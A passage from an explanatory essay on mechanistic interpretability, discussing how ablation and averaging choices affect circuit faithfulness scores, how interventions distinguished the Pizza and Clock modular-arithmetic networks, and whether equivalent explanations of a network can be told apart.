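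Even the method of averaging can change the result. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" above the alternative by 4 points on one sentence and 1 point on another, while the circuit alone gives margins of 2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 3.5/5, or 70%. Averaging the separate percentages, 50% and 150%, gives 100%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. If a researcher replaces activations with averages from sentences of the same form, the circuit still receives information about that form and only has to compute the name. It has to do more if the replacements come from unrelated text, because they don't carry that information. A claim that a circuit is 87% faithful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sentences, scores and replacements the researchers used.

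### Using interventions and behaviour together

Two explanations that predict the same ordinary behaviour may predict different behaviour after an intervention. Zhong and colleagues tested their two algorithms this way, by removing all but one of the circles from each network's representation of numbers. With one circle, a Pizza network should fail when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on that circle, while a Clock network should be unaffected by the distance between them. As predicted, accuracy fell to zero at certain distances in the supposed Pizza network and did not depend on distance in the other.

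Neither kind of evidence would have been enough on its own. The intact networks made no mistakes, so there were no errors to study. Removing circles without predicting the resulting errors would have shown only that the networks needed more than one circle. The two networks may still share a broader procedure, but any account of it has to allow for the difference in their errors.

Biologists can distinguish similar-looking circuits in the same way. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a rhythmic network can shift the timing of its cells, which can reveal how strongly they are connected. Two circuits with the same normal rhythm may respond differently to the current, so the test can find differences that recording the rhythm alone would miss.

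Makelov and colleagues also gave an example of patching that worked, using the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier research on the circuit had shown where the model should hold the information about the repeated name, and patching there changed the answer as expected. With both kinds of evidence, they had better grounds for thinking they had found part of the normal mechanism.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend coordinating methods in this way, by breaking a behaviour into smaller functions, assigning them to parts and testing the assignments with interventions. They argue that because nobody can test a model on every possible input, people need to know how its parts work together to anticipate its behaviour in new situations. The coordination has to run in both directions, as the sentence about Mary's good day shows. The proposed circuit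 gave researchers a reason to try that sentence, and the model's answers then showed that their explanation was incomplete.

Combining evidence can only help researchers choose among explanations that somebody has proposed, and some of these may fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Being unable to choose matters less if the goal is practical. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By that definition, someone could understand a network using either of two explanations that made the same correct predictions.
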